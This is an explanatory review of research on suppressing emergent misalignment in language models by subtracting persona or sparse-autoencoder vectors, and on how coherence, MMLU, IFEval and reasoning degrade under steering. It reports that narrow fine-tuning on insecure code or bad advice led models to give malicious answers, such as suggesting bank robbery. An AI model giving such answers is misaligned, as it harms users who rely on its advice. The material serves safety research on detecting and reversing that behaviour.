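Suppressing a trait that training has built in is closer to the practical problem, because a developer whose model has turned malicious can't fix it by deleting a system prompt. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to ordinary questions.

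Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and tried to reverse it by steering. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. They measured misalignment on 44 prompts, counted only malicious, illegal or unethical content as misaligned, and resampled incoherent answers.

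They found directions by training a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, rather than by taking a difference of means. This gave 2.1 million features, each with its own direction.

1. Find the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after the harmful fine-tuning.
2. Add each one to the original GPT-4o and keep the ten that made it most misaligned.
3. Subtract those ten from the fine-tuned models and measure misalignment again.

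The most powerful feature is active on speech by morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona. They applied it to every token at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 of the typical activation length, and used the highest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less.

Subtracting the toxic persona feature suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, and subtracting the other nine features could suppress it too. Wang and colleagues had picked the ten by what happened when they added them, so the suppression doesn't come from searching 1,000 features for the best suppressor. They plot a dose-response curve for the toxic persona feature and the average decrease in misalignment for each of the ten.

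Retraining provides a baseline for how much misalignment a fix can remove. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on secure code, 35 training steps left 0.1% of answers misaligned, and the same number of steps on correct health advice left 0.5%. Brief retraining is therefore an alternative to steering for developers who can retrain the model, at least for this kind of misalignment.

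Haseeb and Tahir report that Soligo and colleagues (2025) found similar misalignment directions in separately trained models fine-tuned in this way, and that a direction from one model suppressed misalignment in another. Haseeb and Tahir themselves measured how much misaligned behaviour remained after a related intervention. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. In each fine-tuned model, they found the five attention heads that contributed most to its misalignment direction and replaced their outputs with those of the same heads in the original model, run on the same text.

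This is closer to subtraction than it sounds. If a is a head's output in the fine-tuned model and b its output in the original, the swap changes the residual stream m to

m − (a − b)

It subtracts exactly what fine-tuning changed in that head, recalculated at every token, so there is no coefficient to choose. However, it requires running both models at once.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned before | After replacing the five heads | After replacing random heads |
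|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Each figure for the five heads comes from 144 answers to nine prompts, and the random figures are averages over ten sets of heads from the same layers. The control is convincing for the finance and sports models, because replacing random heads didn't help. In the medical model, replacing the five heads did better than replacing random ones by about 11 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 20). Replacing the five heads left about a quarter of the misaligned answers in the finance and sports models and well over half in the medical model.

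Haseeb and Tahir counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent, so a method that made answers incoherent would have appeared to reduce misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a case in which steering Qwen3.5-27B too strongly with a harmful vector left only 4 of 313 answers coherent, making misalignment look low. In Haseeb and Tahir's experiment, however, the number of coherent answers rose slightly in all three models, so incoherence does not explain their result.

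### Whether the original model's vector still fits

A developer would often prefer to extract the persona vector once, from the original model, and reuse it on every later version. But fine-tuning changes the weights and might rotate the direction that represents the trait. Tang and colleagues subtracted their vectors only from the original models, so their results do not cover the fine-tuned versions, where trait scores reached 89 to 100.

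Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained their autoencoder on the base model, before its chat training and before any harmful fine-tuning, and they could still use its features to suppress misalignment in several fine-tuned models. The misalignment direction therefore seems to exist before the harmful training, and the training seems to make the model use it more.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found similar persistence over a much longer stretch of training. Vectors extracted from the earliest usable stage of OLMo-3's pretraining had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, yet they could still bring out the traits in the finished chat model. A vector evidently doesn't have to match a model's current direction closely to steer it. A partial exception was the chat version of Apertus, where evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost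 no effect. These experiments added vectors rather than subtracting them and involved ordinary chat training, so they support the idea only indirectly.

A persona vector can match a trait and still capture only part of it. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature led to recommendations of illegal acts but not to factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice relied more on sarcasm features, and those trained on subtly wrong advice relied more on a feature for understatement. No single feature produced the same mix of misbehaviour as any of the fine-tuned models. Subtracting one direction could therefore stop a model from recommending crimes but not from giving bad medical advice.

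A small dose may be enough for a fine-tuned model. Haseeb and Tahir compared activations at the last prompt token with each model's misalignment direction, and found that fine-tuning raised their cosine similarity by 0.07 to 0.09 at layer 23. Cancelling that shift at that token would take a relative dose of roughly 0.08, near the lower end of the range that Wang and colleagues tried. The estimate is rough because the shift may grow once the model starts to answer, and cancelling it at one layer does not undo the changes that fine-tuning made in later layers.

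### Evil, sycophancy and hallucination compared

The usual questions cannot measure the suppression of evil in an ordinary model, because Llama and Qwen both already score 0. Sycophancy has little room to fall on the judge's scale, where it starts at about 4, but two-option questions reveal far more of it. Hallucination has the most room to fall on the judge's scale, though its starting scores of 11 and 17 are still low.

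System prompts allow a fairer comparison. For each suppression run by Perin and colleagues, the next table shows the fall in average trait score divided by the coefficient that produced it. The last column shows the fall in log-odds divided by the same coefficient, treating the average trait score as if it were a probability.

| Model and trait | Coefficient | Fall in points per unit of c | Fall in log-odds per unit of c |
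|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0.8 | 46 | 3.4 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 1.2 | 32 | 1.9 |
| Llama, hallucination | 1.0 | 18 | 2.3 |
| Qwen, evil | 1.0 | 57 | 2.8 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 2.0 | 27 | 1.4 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 2.0 | 21 | 0.9 |

Evil falls fastest in both models, whether measured in points or in log-odds. Hallucination falls slowest in points, but in Llama it falls faster than sycophancy in log-odds. Llama's hallucination score started at 97.5, where an S-shaped curve is nearly flat, so the first part of the subtraction would have had little effect on the score. In Qwen, hallucination falls slowest on both scales, although the choice of layer may have limited the drop.

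These rates also depend on the lengths of the vectors, so evil may fall fastest partly because its vector is longer.

Izawa and colleagues' comparison of sites avoids this problem because its scores don't depend on the size of the coefficient. At the usual site, evil scored highest for suppression and hallucination lowest in both models. In Tang and colleagues' results, Llama's text became incoherent under the hallucination vector but not under the sycophancy vector. Together, these results are reasonably good evidence that hallucination is harder to suppress in Llama without losing coherence. The evidence is weaker for Qwen because both traits ended below 6 at c = 3 with coherence above 89.

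One reason for the difference may be that evil is a manner of speaking that a model can drop all at once, whereas hallucination often comes from not knowing the answer. Subtracting a vector can't supply the missing fact. At best it can make the model admit ignorance or decline to answer, and the hallucination vector does seem to be linked to declining. Tang and colleagues also tried adding persona vectors during fine-tuning and removing them afterwards, to stop the model from learning the trait. Used this way with a coefficient of 3, the hallucination vector cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72% to 4% in the 7B Qwen model, while the hallucination score stayed at 77.

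## When coherence and benchmark scores collapse

Subtracting too much of a persona vector can damage a model in four ways. The text can become incoherent. The model can lose knowledge and fail factual questions it used to answer correctly. It can stop following instructions, such as a request for exactly three paragraphs. It can also get worse at problems that take many steps, even while every sentence still reads well. These kinds of damage begin at different coefficients, so a good score on a test for one kind doesn't rule out the other kinds.

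### Coherence under subtraction and addition

Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward and away from six traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion, and a defeatist persona they call "loser". They steered at the usual site, the residual stream after the MLP. At each coefficient, the model wrote 200 responses per trait, half under prompts that call for the trait and half under prompts that call for its absence. They repeated this five times and averaged the results.

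Izawa and colleagues found that subtracting the persona vector reduced coherence once the coefficient was large enough to suppress the trait excessively. Coherence fell at smaller coefficients and more steeply when they added the vector instead. This asymmetry held for all six traits in both models.

The comparison of intervention sites gives a rough idea of how much subtracting and adding a vector differ. Its summary score averages the best trait result at coherence levels of 80 and above. At the usual site in Qwen, subtracting the evil vector scored 99.4, so the model could lose the trait almost completely while its text stayed readable. Adding the same vector under prompts that call for kindness scored only 14.3, because the text became incoherent before the model became very malicious. For sycophancy, subtracting scored 76.3 and adding scored 22.7.

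Hallucination in Llama is an exception, with 18.7 for subtracting and 26.4 for adding. The layer used for that comparison may have hurt the subtraction, but it still isn't safe to assume the asymmetry holds for every trait and layer.

Izawa and colleagues attribute the difference to how unusual the resulting behaviour is. A chat model almost never writes malicious text, so adding the evil vector pushes it towards states it rarely reaches on its own. Subtracting the vector pushes it back towards ordinary behaviour, at least at first.

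The system prompt may also contribute. Under a prompt that calls for the trait, subtraction first moves activations towards the neutral mean, while addition immediately takes them outside the range seen in the extraction responses. Under a prompt that calls for the trait's absence, the effects are reversed.

Starting position can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues' models mostly stayed coherent at c = 3 on ordinary prompts. Chat models seem to stay coherent even when steered well past neutral, perhaps because training has already made them polite, honest and restrained.

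### What the broken text looks like

Izawa and colleagues published example responses from Qwen2.5-7B with their scores. In these examples, the system prompt and the added vector both pushed the model toward the trait. This is the harshest of the four combinations of prompt and sign, so the coefficients below don't show how much one can subtract. Each pair of scores is for a single response.

| Coefficient added | Humour: trait | Humour: coherence | Passion: trait | Passion: coherence | Loser: trait | Loser: coherence |
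|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | 78 | 93 | 94 | 54 | 90 |
| 1.0 | 91 | 46 | 98 | 92 | 89 | 71 |
| 1.5 | 87 | 11 | 99 | 85 | 90 | 59 |
| 2.5 | 56 | 0 | 73 | 19 | 96 | 37 |

The humorous response had lost much of its coherence at a coefficient of 1, while the passionate one was still coherent at 1.5. The coefficient at which text becomes incoherent varies by vector, even when all three vectors are applied at the same layer of the same model.

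The humorous responses answered a question about how to recycle household items. Without steering, the model gave a numbered list with a joke about each material. At 1.0 it still gave a list, but the jokes digressed into film references. At 1.5 the sentences no longer connected to each other. At 2.5 the answer contained stretches such as "like, just like, like, like, like, like, no like" and no advice about recycling.

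Loops like this are a typical result of subtracting or adding too much of the vector. The change makes the same few words more likely at every step, and language models also tend to continue patterns already in the text. Once a word has appeared several times in a row, both effects make another repetition more likely.

The three people who checked the judge's scores for Izawa and colleagues noticed milder symptoms in responses with low coherence, which often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks. These were most common for the passion, humour and sycophancy traits, and less common for evil, hallucination and loser. All of those responses had high trait scores, so the capitals may come from exaggerated enthusiasm, and broken text under subtraction could look different.

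### What MMLU, IFEval and perplexity register

Izawa and colleagues report that in the same sweeps, MMLU accuracy dropped by no more than 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at coefficients where the generated text had become incoherent.

The exception may be due to what the hallucination vector contains. Half of its extraction prompts tell the model to invent an answer when it doesn't know one, and the other half tell it to admit that it doesn't know. Subtracting the vector should therefore make the model more likely to admit ignorance, which earns no credit on a multiple-choice test. If so, the lower score comes more from the model guessing less often than from a loss of knowledge.

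As the coefficient increased, IFEval scores declined modestly, and coherence collapsed before the scores showed a problem. IFEval's automatic checks would catch only some of the broken responses, such as text in capitals when the prompt asks for lower case, or text without line breaks when the prompt specifies a number of paragraphs.

Instruction following can also suffer while the text stays coherent. In an ablation experiment on Qwen, Izawa and colleagues silenced heads without reducing coherence or MMLU scores. IFEval scores held steady when they silenced heads in layers 20 and 15, but apparently fell once they also silenced those in layer 19. Silencing heads is a different intervention from subtracting a vector, so this doesn't show that subtraction would have the same effect.

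Perplexity was no more reliable as a guide to coherence. In Qwen, adding and subtracting the vector raised perplexity by similar amounts, although coherence fell much sooner with addition. In Llama, perplexity rose mostly with addition, which roughly matched the fall in coherence.

Perplexity can miss a collapse, as an invented example shows. In a looping response, the original model gives 80% of the tokens a probability of 0.9, because they repeat earlier text, and the other 20% a probability of 0.05. The response's perplexity is about 2.0. A sensible answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.4 has a perplexity of 2.5, so the loop gets the better score. A collapse can also produce text that is strange without being repetitive, which has a high perplexity.

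Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, had more success with a related measure. They steered models that had a malicious system prompt, then calculated how probable the resulting text was for the unsteered model under a well-behaved system prompt. The steered text was most probable at about the same settings that a judge model rated best. But this probability depends on how well behaved the text is as well as how fluent it is, so removing the trait could raise it even if fluency declined slightly.

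### Why a multiple-choice score can survive

An MMLU answer is a single letter. To get it right, the model only has to rank the correct letter above the other three, so its confidence can fall a long way before the score changes.

Suppose the model gives the four answer letters scores of 6, 3, 2 and 2, and the first letter is correct. After the softmax, the correct letter has a probability of 92%. If steering changes the scores to 5, 4, 2 and 2, that probability falls to 68%, but the correct letter still has the highest score, so the accuracy stays the same.

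A shift of that size affects free text because Izawa and colleagues generated the responses for the judge at a temperature of 1.0, where the model draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. When a token has a probability of 68%, the model picks a different one about one time in three. For MMLU and IFEval they used a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most likely token. Part of the gap between coherence and the benchmark scores may therefore come from the difference in temperature. It is hard to say how much, because always picking the most likely token can also make repetitive loops more likely.

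Errors in free text also accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of sending the response off course, a one-token answer stays on course 99% of the time, but a 200-token response does so only 13% of the time. Each mistake then becomes part of the context for the tokens that follow.

The choice of tokens to steer also matters. Izawa and colleagues steered only the response tokens, so the question and the four options kept their original activations. The model computes the first token of its answer at the last position of the prompt. If that token is the answer letter and steering begins only after it, the subtraction cannot affect the letter. The drop for hallucination suggests that the subtraction had at least some effect on the answers, but an MMLU score obtained this way is weak evidence that the model's knowledge would remain intact in a long explanation.

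### Studies that find benchmark losses

Herbster and colleagues found the opposite pattern: benchmark scores fell while the text stayed coherent. They steered two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B, towards honesty and towards compassion. In the honesty tests, the system prompt gives the model a role and describes a mistake it made earlier, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. The prompt then instructs the model to deflect when the affected user asks about the mistake.

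Adding an honesty vector is very close to subtracting a persona vector, because it is the same as subtracting a dishonesty vector. Herbster and colleagues computed their vector with logistic regression, which finds the direction that best separates two groups, and report that the result closely matched the difference of means. They also scaled the vector so that a coefficient of 1 covers the distance between the two groups, as it does for a raw persona vector.

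They searched over layers and coefficients for the setting that produced the strongest trait while keeping at least 90% of the well-behaved model's coherence. On Llama, the best settings were around layer 26 for honesty and layer 29 for compassion. Across the three steering methods they compared, these settings gave honesty scores of about 62 to 77 with coherence of 87 to 89, and compassion scores of about 71 to 78 with coherence of 87 to 95.

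Herbster and colleagues found that, at these settings, adding a fixed multiple of the vector lowered scores on all three of their benchmarks, and larger coefficients made the scores collapse. The benchmarks were MMLU, MT-Bench, which uses open-ended questions over more than one turn, and AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares each answer with one from the unsteered model. They treat an AlpacaEval win rate below 50% as a loss of capability. Style can't explain the drop on MMLU, but it might also lower the AlpacaEval win rate, for instance if the judge prefers the unsteered answer because the steered one offers sympathy to someone who asked for a recipe.

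| | Izawa and colleagues | Herbster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 7 and 8 billion parameters | 27 and 70 billion parameters |
| Depth of the steered layer | 50% to 71% | 33% to 36% (Llama) |
| Steered tokens | Response only | Response only, or prompt and response |
| What the coherence score covers | Clarity and understanding of the question | Fluency, structure and grammar |
| MMLU | Within 0.5%, except for hallucination | Lower even at the chosen settings |

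The amount subtracted probably doesn't explain the difference. Izawa and colleagues subtracted enough to make the text incoherent, and MMLU scores still held, whereas Herbster and colleagues saw scores drop at settings where the text was fluent. The test format can't fully explain it either, since both groups used MMLU.

Herbster and colleagues' judge rated only the quality of the language, so a fluent answer that misread the question could score well. With a stricter rubric, coherence might have fallen along with the benchmarks. This would explain why coherence scores stayed high in their experiments, but not why MMLU scores fell there and held steady in Izawa and colleagues' experiments.

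Where the edit is made is a more promising explanation for that. Herbster and colleagues steered Llama about a third of the way through the network, where more of the later processing depends on the edited activations. *Control Reinforcement Learning* also found that large coefficients lowered MMLU scores more in early layers. Steering the prompt could also matter, because it changes the activations of the question itself. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered every position of the prompt, and their MMLU scores fell as they added more of the evil vector. Zhu and Zhu found less damage to general ability when they steered only a few tokens.

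The choice of vector may also matter, since honesty and hallucination both concern which claims the model makes, while compassion has no such connection to factual questions. One could separate these explanations by running MMLU on a single model with a single vector at several layers, with and without steering the prompt.

Fixed subtraction pushes every token equally, but Herbster and colleagues' other two methods leave a token alone if its activation already lies on the honest or compassionate side of a boundary. The method that makes the smallest corrections near the boundary preserved benchmark scores best. The other pushes every token below the boundary to a fixed target, and it lost capability only with the honesty vector on Llama. There, the activations of ordinary benchmark questions fell near or below the boundary, so the method steered them even though nothing was wrong with them.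 The losses therefore seem to come largely from pushing tokens that didn't need it, which fixed subtraction does on every ordinary prompt.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Stickland and colleagues that strong steering could in some cases reduce a model's general performance by about as much as halving the computation used for pretraining. Theory also predicts that steering reduces performance, at least for a perfectly trained model.

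### Damage that builds up over a conversation

Steering can cause damage that appears only over several turns, so single responses may not show it. Herbster and colleagues had the steered model talk to an unsteered copy of itself that played the user. The honesty conversations lasted five turns, and the simulated user asked about a different part of the failure in each turn. The compassion conversations lasted ten turns, and the simulated user was someone in distress.

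Repetition was measured by counting the sentences that closely matched a sentence from an earlier turn, and the four-word sequences that had appeared in an earlier turn. Both counts rise in any long conversation, so they were also taken without steering. Of the three methods, adding a fixed multiple of the vector caused the most repetition, both within and between turns. In the compassion conversations, it also made coherence decline over the ten turns, while the two selective methods kept it steady.

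A coefficient that passes a single-answer test can therefore be too large for a chatbot. Repetition across turns is also easy to overlook, because each reply may score well if the judge isn't given the earlier ones.

### When broken text passes for suppression

Incoherent text usually shows little of any trait. This complicates suppression experiments, because researchers are also hoping for a low trait score.

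The loss of coherence is easiest to see when adding a vector. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, followed the 2025 extraction procedure for 50 behaviours and added the vectors at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with coefficients from 1 to 20. The behaviours included formatting habits (such as double spacing), personality traits, misaligned behaviour, stock characters (such as a pirate) and public figures (such as Marie Curie). GPT-4.1 rated each response for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

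Trait scores typically peaked at low to moderate coefficients and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at large coefficients. Adding more of a trait's own vector shouldn't make a working model show less of the trait, so scores most likely fell after the peak because the text was breaking down. Only a minority of behaviours, mostly related to formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

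Averaged over all trials, steered responses scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 when Bas and Novak asked the model to play the part. They scored 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. Steered responses were also more often repetitive or unrelated to the question. These averages understate how well steering can work if they include the larger coefficients, which nobody would choose in practice.

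The same problem affects one of their main conclusions. The table shows the average trait scores for four of the five groups.

| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. That is plausible, but they also report that the public-figure responses lost quality early, so some of the low score may come from incoherent text rather than missing biographical facts. Comparing the trait scores of only the coherent responses would help separate the two causes.

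Bas and Novak also looked for ways to predict how well a vector would work. The separation between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with the average trait score that steering achieved (r = −0.045). The amount of data mattered more. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples kept working, and the text stayed coherent, up to higher coefficients. They suggest that a larger set averages out noise in the vector, so steering would add less irrelevant material to the activations.

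Subtracting the vector is supposed to lower the trait score, and the score keeps falling when the text becomes incoherent, so there is no peak to reveal the collapse. In the following invented example, incoherent responses always get a trait score of 0.

| c | Share of broken responses | Trait score of readable responses | Average trait score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 0% | 50 | 50 |
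| 2 | 20% | 45 | 36 |
| 3 | 70% | 45 | 13.5 |

The readable responses at c = 3 show only slightly less of the trait than those at c = 1. The rest of the drop in the average comes from unusable text, so the average makes c = 3 look much more successful than it is.

An average coherence score doesn't fully protect against this. If the readable responses score 100 and the broken ones 0, the average coherence at c = 2 is 80, which would meet the threshold that Izawa and colleagues used. Yet one response in five is broken, and the trait score across all responses is nine points lower than across the readable ones.

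How much broken text lowers the trait score also depends on the trait. The looping answer about recycling still scored 56 for humour with a coherence of almost 0, and the loser persona scored 96 at a coherence of 37. A judge can recognise a tone in sentence fragments. Broken text should lower hallucination scores more, because a response has to make a claim before a judge can call that claim invented. It may have lowered the score in this way when Tang and colleagues subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama.

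### The cost to reasoning

Subtracting an amount that leaves ordinary answers intact could still harm performance on problems that take many steps. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, ran a small test of this with a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Such models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering.

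The vector they subtracted was a sparse autoencoder feature from the model's last layer, not a persona vector. The feature was linked to the habit of checking a conclusion by a different method or with specific cases. They subtracted it at every token while the model worked on AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems from 2024.

| | Without steering | With the feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|
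| Checks per response | 13 | 9 |
| Length of the reasoning | 14,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens |
| Accuracy | 46.7% | 43.3% |

Part of the drop in checking comes from the responses being shorter. Checks fell by about 30% per response but only about 19% per thousand tokens.

The two accuracy figures correspond to 14 and 13 correct answers out of 30. A difference of one problem could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that accuracy fell. Fang and colleagues suggest that suppressing a habit throughout a solution may remove some useful steps. If so, this damage differs from a collapse, because the text can stay fluent while the model checks less of its work.

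There is less reason to expect this from an evil vector, since solving an equation doesn't involve malice. But long reasoning is a risk with any vector. If a subtraction gave each token a one in 10,000 chance of introducing an error that the model never corrects, a 200-token answer would avoid such errors 98% of the time, but a 12,000-token solution would avoid them only 30% of the time. Reasoning models catch some of their own mistakes, which would reduce the loss, but the problem would hardly show up in a test with short answers.

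## Rules for choosing the coefficient

To choose a coefficient, a researcher tries several, scores the responses at each one, and applies a rule to pick the best. Different rules can lead to very different coefficients from the same data. The numbers below come from an invented sweep (a series of tests at increasing coefficients) in which the system prompt calls for the trait. The last column shows the average trait score after subtracting random vectors of the same length.

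| c | Trait score | Coherence score | Trait score with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 92 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 90 | 78 |
| 1 | 30 | 85 | 72 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 78 | 60 |
| 2 | 6 | 60 | 35 |
| 2.5 | 15 | 35 | 20 |

The same sweep supports three different coefficients, depending on the rule used to choose. The trait score is lowest at c = 2, where it is 6. If the researcher accepts only coherence scores of 80 or more, the best choice is c = 1, which leaves a trait score of 30. With a minimum coherence score of 70, the best choice is c = 1.5, which leaves a trait score of 12.

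### The largest effect on the trait

The simplest rule is to choose the coefficient with the lowest trait score, and the usual layer search works the same way. This rule works poorly for subtraction because incoherent text also tends to score low. In the example, it gives c = 2, where coherence has dropped from 92 to 60.

The rule stops there only because the trait score happens to rise again at 2.5. With a trait such as hallucination, the score might have kept falling as the text broke down, and the rule would then have selected the coefficient that gave the worst output in the sweep.

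### A coherence floor

A safer rule is to discard every coefficient that takes coherence below a minimum, then choose the one with the lowest trait score from the rest. Perin and colleagues used a minimum of 70, but they applied it when adding the vectors rather than subtracting them. When they subtracted Llama's hallucination vector, coherence was still 80, so a larger coefficient might have suppressed more of the trait while keeping coherence above 70.

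Herbster and colleagues used a relative floor of 90% of the well-behaved model's coherence, or about 85.5 in their honesty tests and 84.6 in their compassion tests. In the invented sweep, this floor is 82.8 (90% of 92), so the rule gives c = 1.

The gap between the two fixed floors in the example comes partly from testing so few coefficients. If the scores change linearly between tests, coherence reaches 80 at c ≈ 1.36, where the trait score is about 17, and 70 at c ≈ 1.72, where the trait score is about 9. Lowering the floor from 80 to 70 then reduces the trait score by about 8 points rather than 18, so it is worth testing a few more coefficients near the floor before debating where to set it.

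A coefficient just above the floor may also be close to a steep drop in performance. Herbster and colleagues found that with fixed steering, small changes in the layer or the coefficient sharply reduced performance. In their compassion tests, where they had selected a coefficient of 2, responses grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at coefficients of 4 and above. Response length is easy to record, so it is a useful extra warning sign.

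### Who should set the floor

The floor sets how much damage to the text is acceptable in return for less of the trait. That depends on what the model is for, so whoever deploys the model and answers to its users should decide. Researchers need a shared floor to compare methods fairly, but that floor may not be right for a product.

Judges also use different rubrics, so a developer can't take a floor such as 70 from one study and apply it to another judge's scores.

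Researchers could base the coherence floor on human judgment by showing people pairs of answers, one steered and one not, at several levels of coherence. The floor would be the lowest level at which people rarely object to the steered answer.

The coefficient should also depend on how harmful the trait is. For a writing assistant that flatters its users a little, it makes sense to set a high floor on text quality and accept some flattery. A developer might tolerate clumsier text from a model that encourages crime, although a model that needs so much subtraction may not be fit for release.

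An average can hide useless responses, so it is sensible to limit their share as well, as Wang and colleagues at OpenAI did with their 10% limit. The developer should write down the limits before running the sweep. Otherwise it is easy to choose a coefficient first and then find a floor that justifies it.

Coherence scores don't measure every ability that subtraction can damage. Perin and colleagues also measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that take several steps. Unsteered Llama solved 77.1% of them, and subtracting a single persona vector left accuracy between 74.9% and 77.3%. Subtracting all three vectors together reduced it to 55.0%, but reduced MMLU accuracy only from 68.3% to 67.0%. A limit based on MMLU would not have detected this loss, so the limits should include at least one task that requires several steps of reasoning.

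### Finding the breaking point first

A fixed grid of coefficients can waste tests. If the vector is short, every coefficient may be too weak, and if it is long, most of them may produce nonsense. A two-step search avoids this by first finding where the output breaks down:

1. Using a few prompts, double the coefficient until the responses are clearly broken, then test values in between to narrow down where this happens.
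2. Decide on a quality budget, meaning how much coherence and benchmark accuracy the model may lose.
3. Test closely spaced coefficients below the breaking point on many more prompts, and choose the one with the lowest trait score within the budget.

In the first step of the invented sweep, the researcher might test coefficients of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Coherence is poor at 2 and would presumably be close to 0 at 4, so the researcher could concentrate the remaining tests between 1 and 2. The first step narrows the range, but it doesn't show that every coefficient below the breaking point is safe, because a few prompts won't reveal failures that are rare or that appear only in long conversations.

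Published studies have used parts of this procedure. Kelkar and colleagues set their ranges by watching where the output degraded, which resembles the first step, but their selection rule had no quality budget. Zhu and Zhu did use a budget. They chose the strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's score on a capability benchmark, but they tested only four widely spaced relative doses (0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10).

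Zhu and Zhu's grid has no coefficients between 0.1 and 1, so it may have skipped the most useful range for steering every token. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used coefficients between 0.3 and 0.55 for persona vectors in OLMo-3-7B, which is also one of Zhu and Zhu's models.

Requiring a model to keep 80% of its accuracy is also lenient. A model that normally answers 60% of the questions correctly could drop to 48% and still qualify. But this rule would have excluded the three-vector subtraction in Llama, which kept only 71% of the model's accuracy on GSM8K.

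### The greatest distance from random vectors

Kelkar and colleagues chose the coefficient at which the real vector's effect differed most, in the direction they expected, from the average effect of ten random vectors with the same coefficient. In the invented sweep, the two trait scores differ by 23, 42, 48, 29 and 5 for coefficients from 0.5 to 2.5, so the rule gives c = 1.5.

The advantage of this rule is that it discounts effects that subtracting any vector of the same size would have. Once the coefficient is large enough for random vectors to damage the text too, the distance shrinks, as it does at 2 and 2.5 in the example. But this works only if the real vector and the random ones damage the text at similar coefficients. If the random vectors had left the trait score at 75 at c = 2, the distance would have been 69, and the rule would have given c = 2 despite a coherence score of 60.

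Kelkar and colleagues flagged settings where the output degraded but did not use the flags when choosing coefficients. For the Pacifist vector on Qwen, the rule gave a coefficient of 500, at which Qwen produced repetitive loops in response to all 16 factual claims, and they left the vector out of their main results.

The rule can also select a coefficient that moves the behaviour the wrong way. Kelkar and colleagues expected the Peacekeeper vector to make Qwen more sycophantic, but their rule led them to subtract it at a length of 200, which lowered sycophancy. The rule probably selected that setting because random vectors lowered sycophancy even more there, so the Peacekeeper vector appeared to raise it by comparison.

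The researcher can fix both problems by first discarding coefficients that exceed the quality budget or fail to improve on the unsteered model, and only then comparing the rest with random vectors. In the example, this gives c = 1.5 with a floor of 70 and c = 1 with a floor of 80.

Whether the comparison with random vectors should decide the coefficient depends on the purpose. It matters most to a researcher who wants to know whether the direction itself causes the effect. A developer may care only that the trait is gone and the text is good, but if random vectors can match the effect, that is a reason to suspect hidden damage.

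### Separate questions for tuning and testing

Choosing the best result from a sweep makes that result look better than it is. Suppose five coefficients all have a true trait score of 20, and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points because it uses a limited set of questions. The lowest of the five measurements will be about 16.5 on average. Reporting that score would overstate the suppression, because the 3.5-point difference is due to chance. Testing the same coefficient on new questions would give a score of about 20.

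When a rule sets a coherence floor, a coefficient whose true coherence is slightly below it can pass by chance, so selected coefficients tend to do a little worse on new questions. The solution is to choose the coefficient on one set of questions and measure its effect on another. Neither set should include the questions used to extract the vector.

Kelkar and colleagues divided their 300 philosophy questions into halves for tuning and testing. They kept the two versions of each question, which differ only in the order of the answers, in the same half. The procedure then had three steps:

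1. Choose the best coefficient for each vector on five different tuning splits.
2. Keep the coefficient that won most often.
3. Measure the effect of that coefficient, without changing it, on three test splits.

For example, if the five winners were 200, 200, 100, 200 and 500, the choice would be 200. Taking the most frequent winner prevents one unusual split from deciding the outcome.

Each test split shared no questions with its own tuning split, but some of its questions appeared in the tuning splits of other runs. Kelkar and colleagues reconstructed the overlap from their released code and found 19, 18 and 22 such questions in the three test splits of 150 questions each (12% to 15%). They did not measure how much the overlap affected the results.

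This overlap probably has a small effect, because it could influence only the choice among eight widely spaced coefficients and most of the test questions were new. The overlap among the three test splits is a bigger limitation. Three sets of 150 can't be drawn from 300 questions without repeats, so agreement between the three tests is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent experiments.

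Zhu and Zhu set aside 50 examples for choosing the layer and strength and excluded them from the final evaluation. With so few examples, an accuracy of around 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, which is large enough that a researcher could accept a damaging coefficient or reject a good one.

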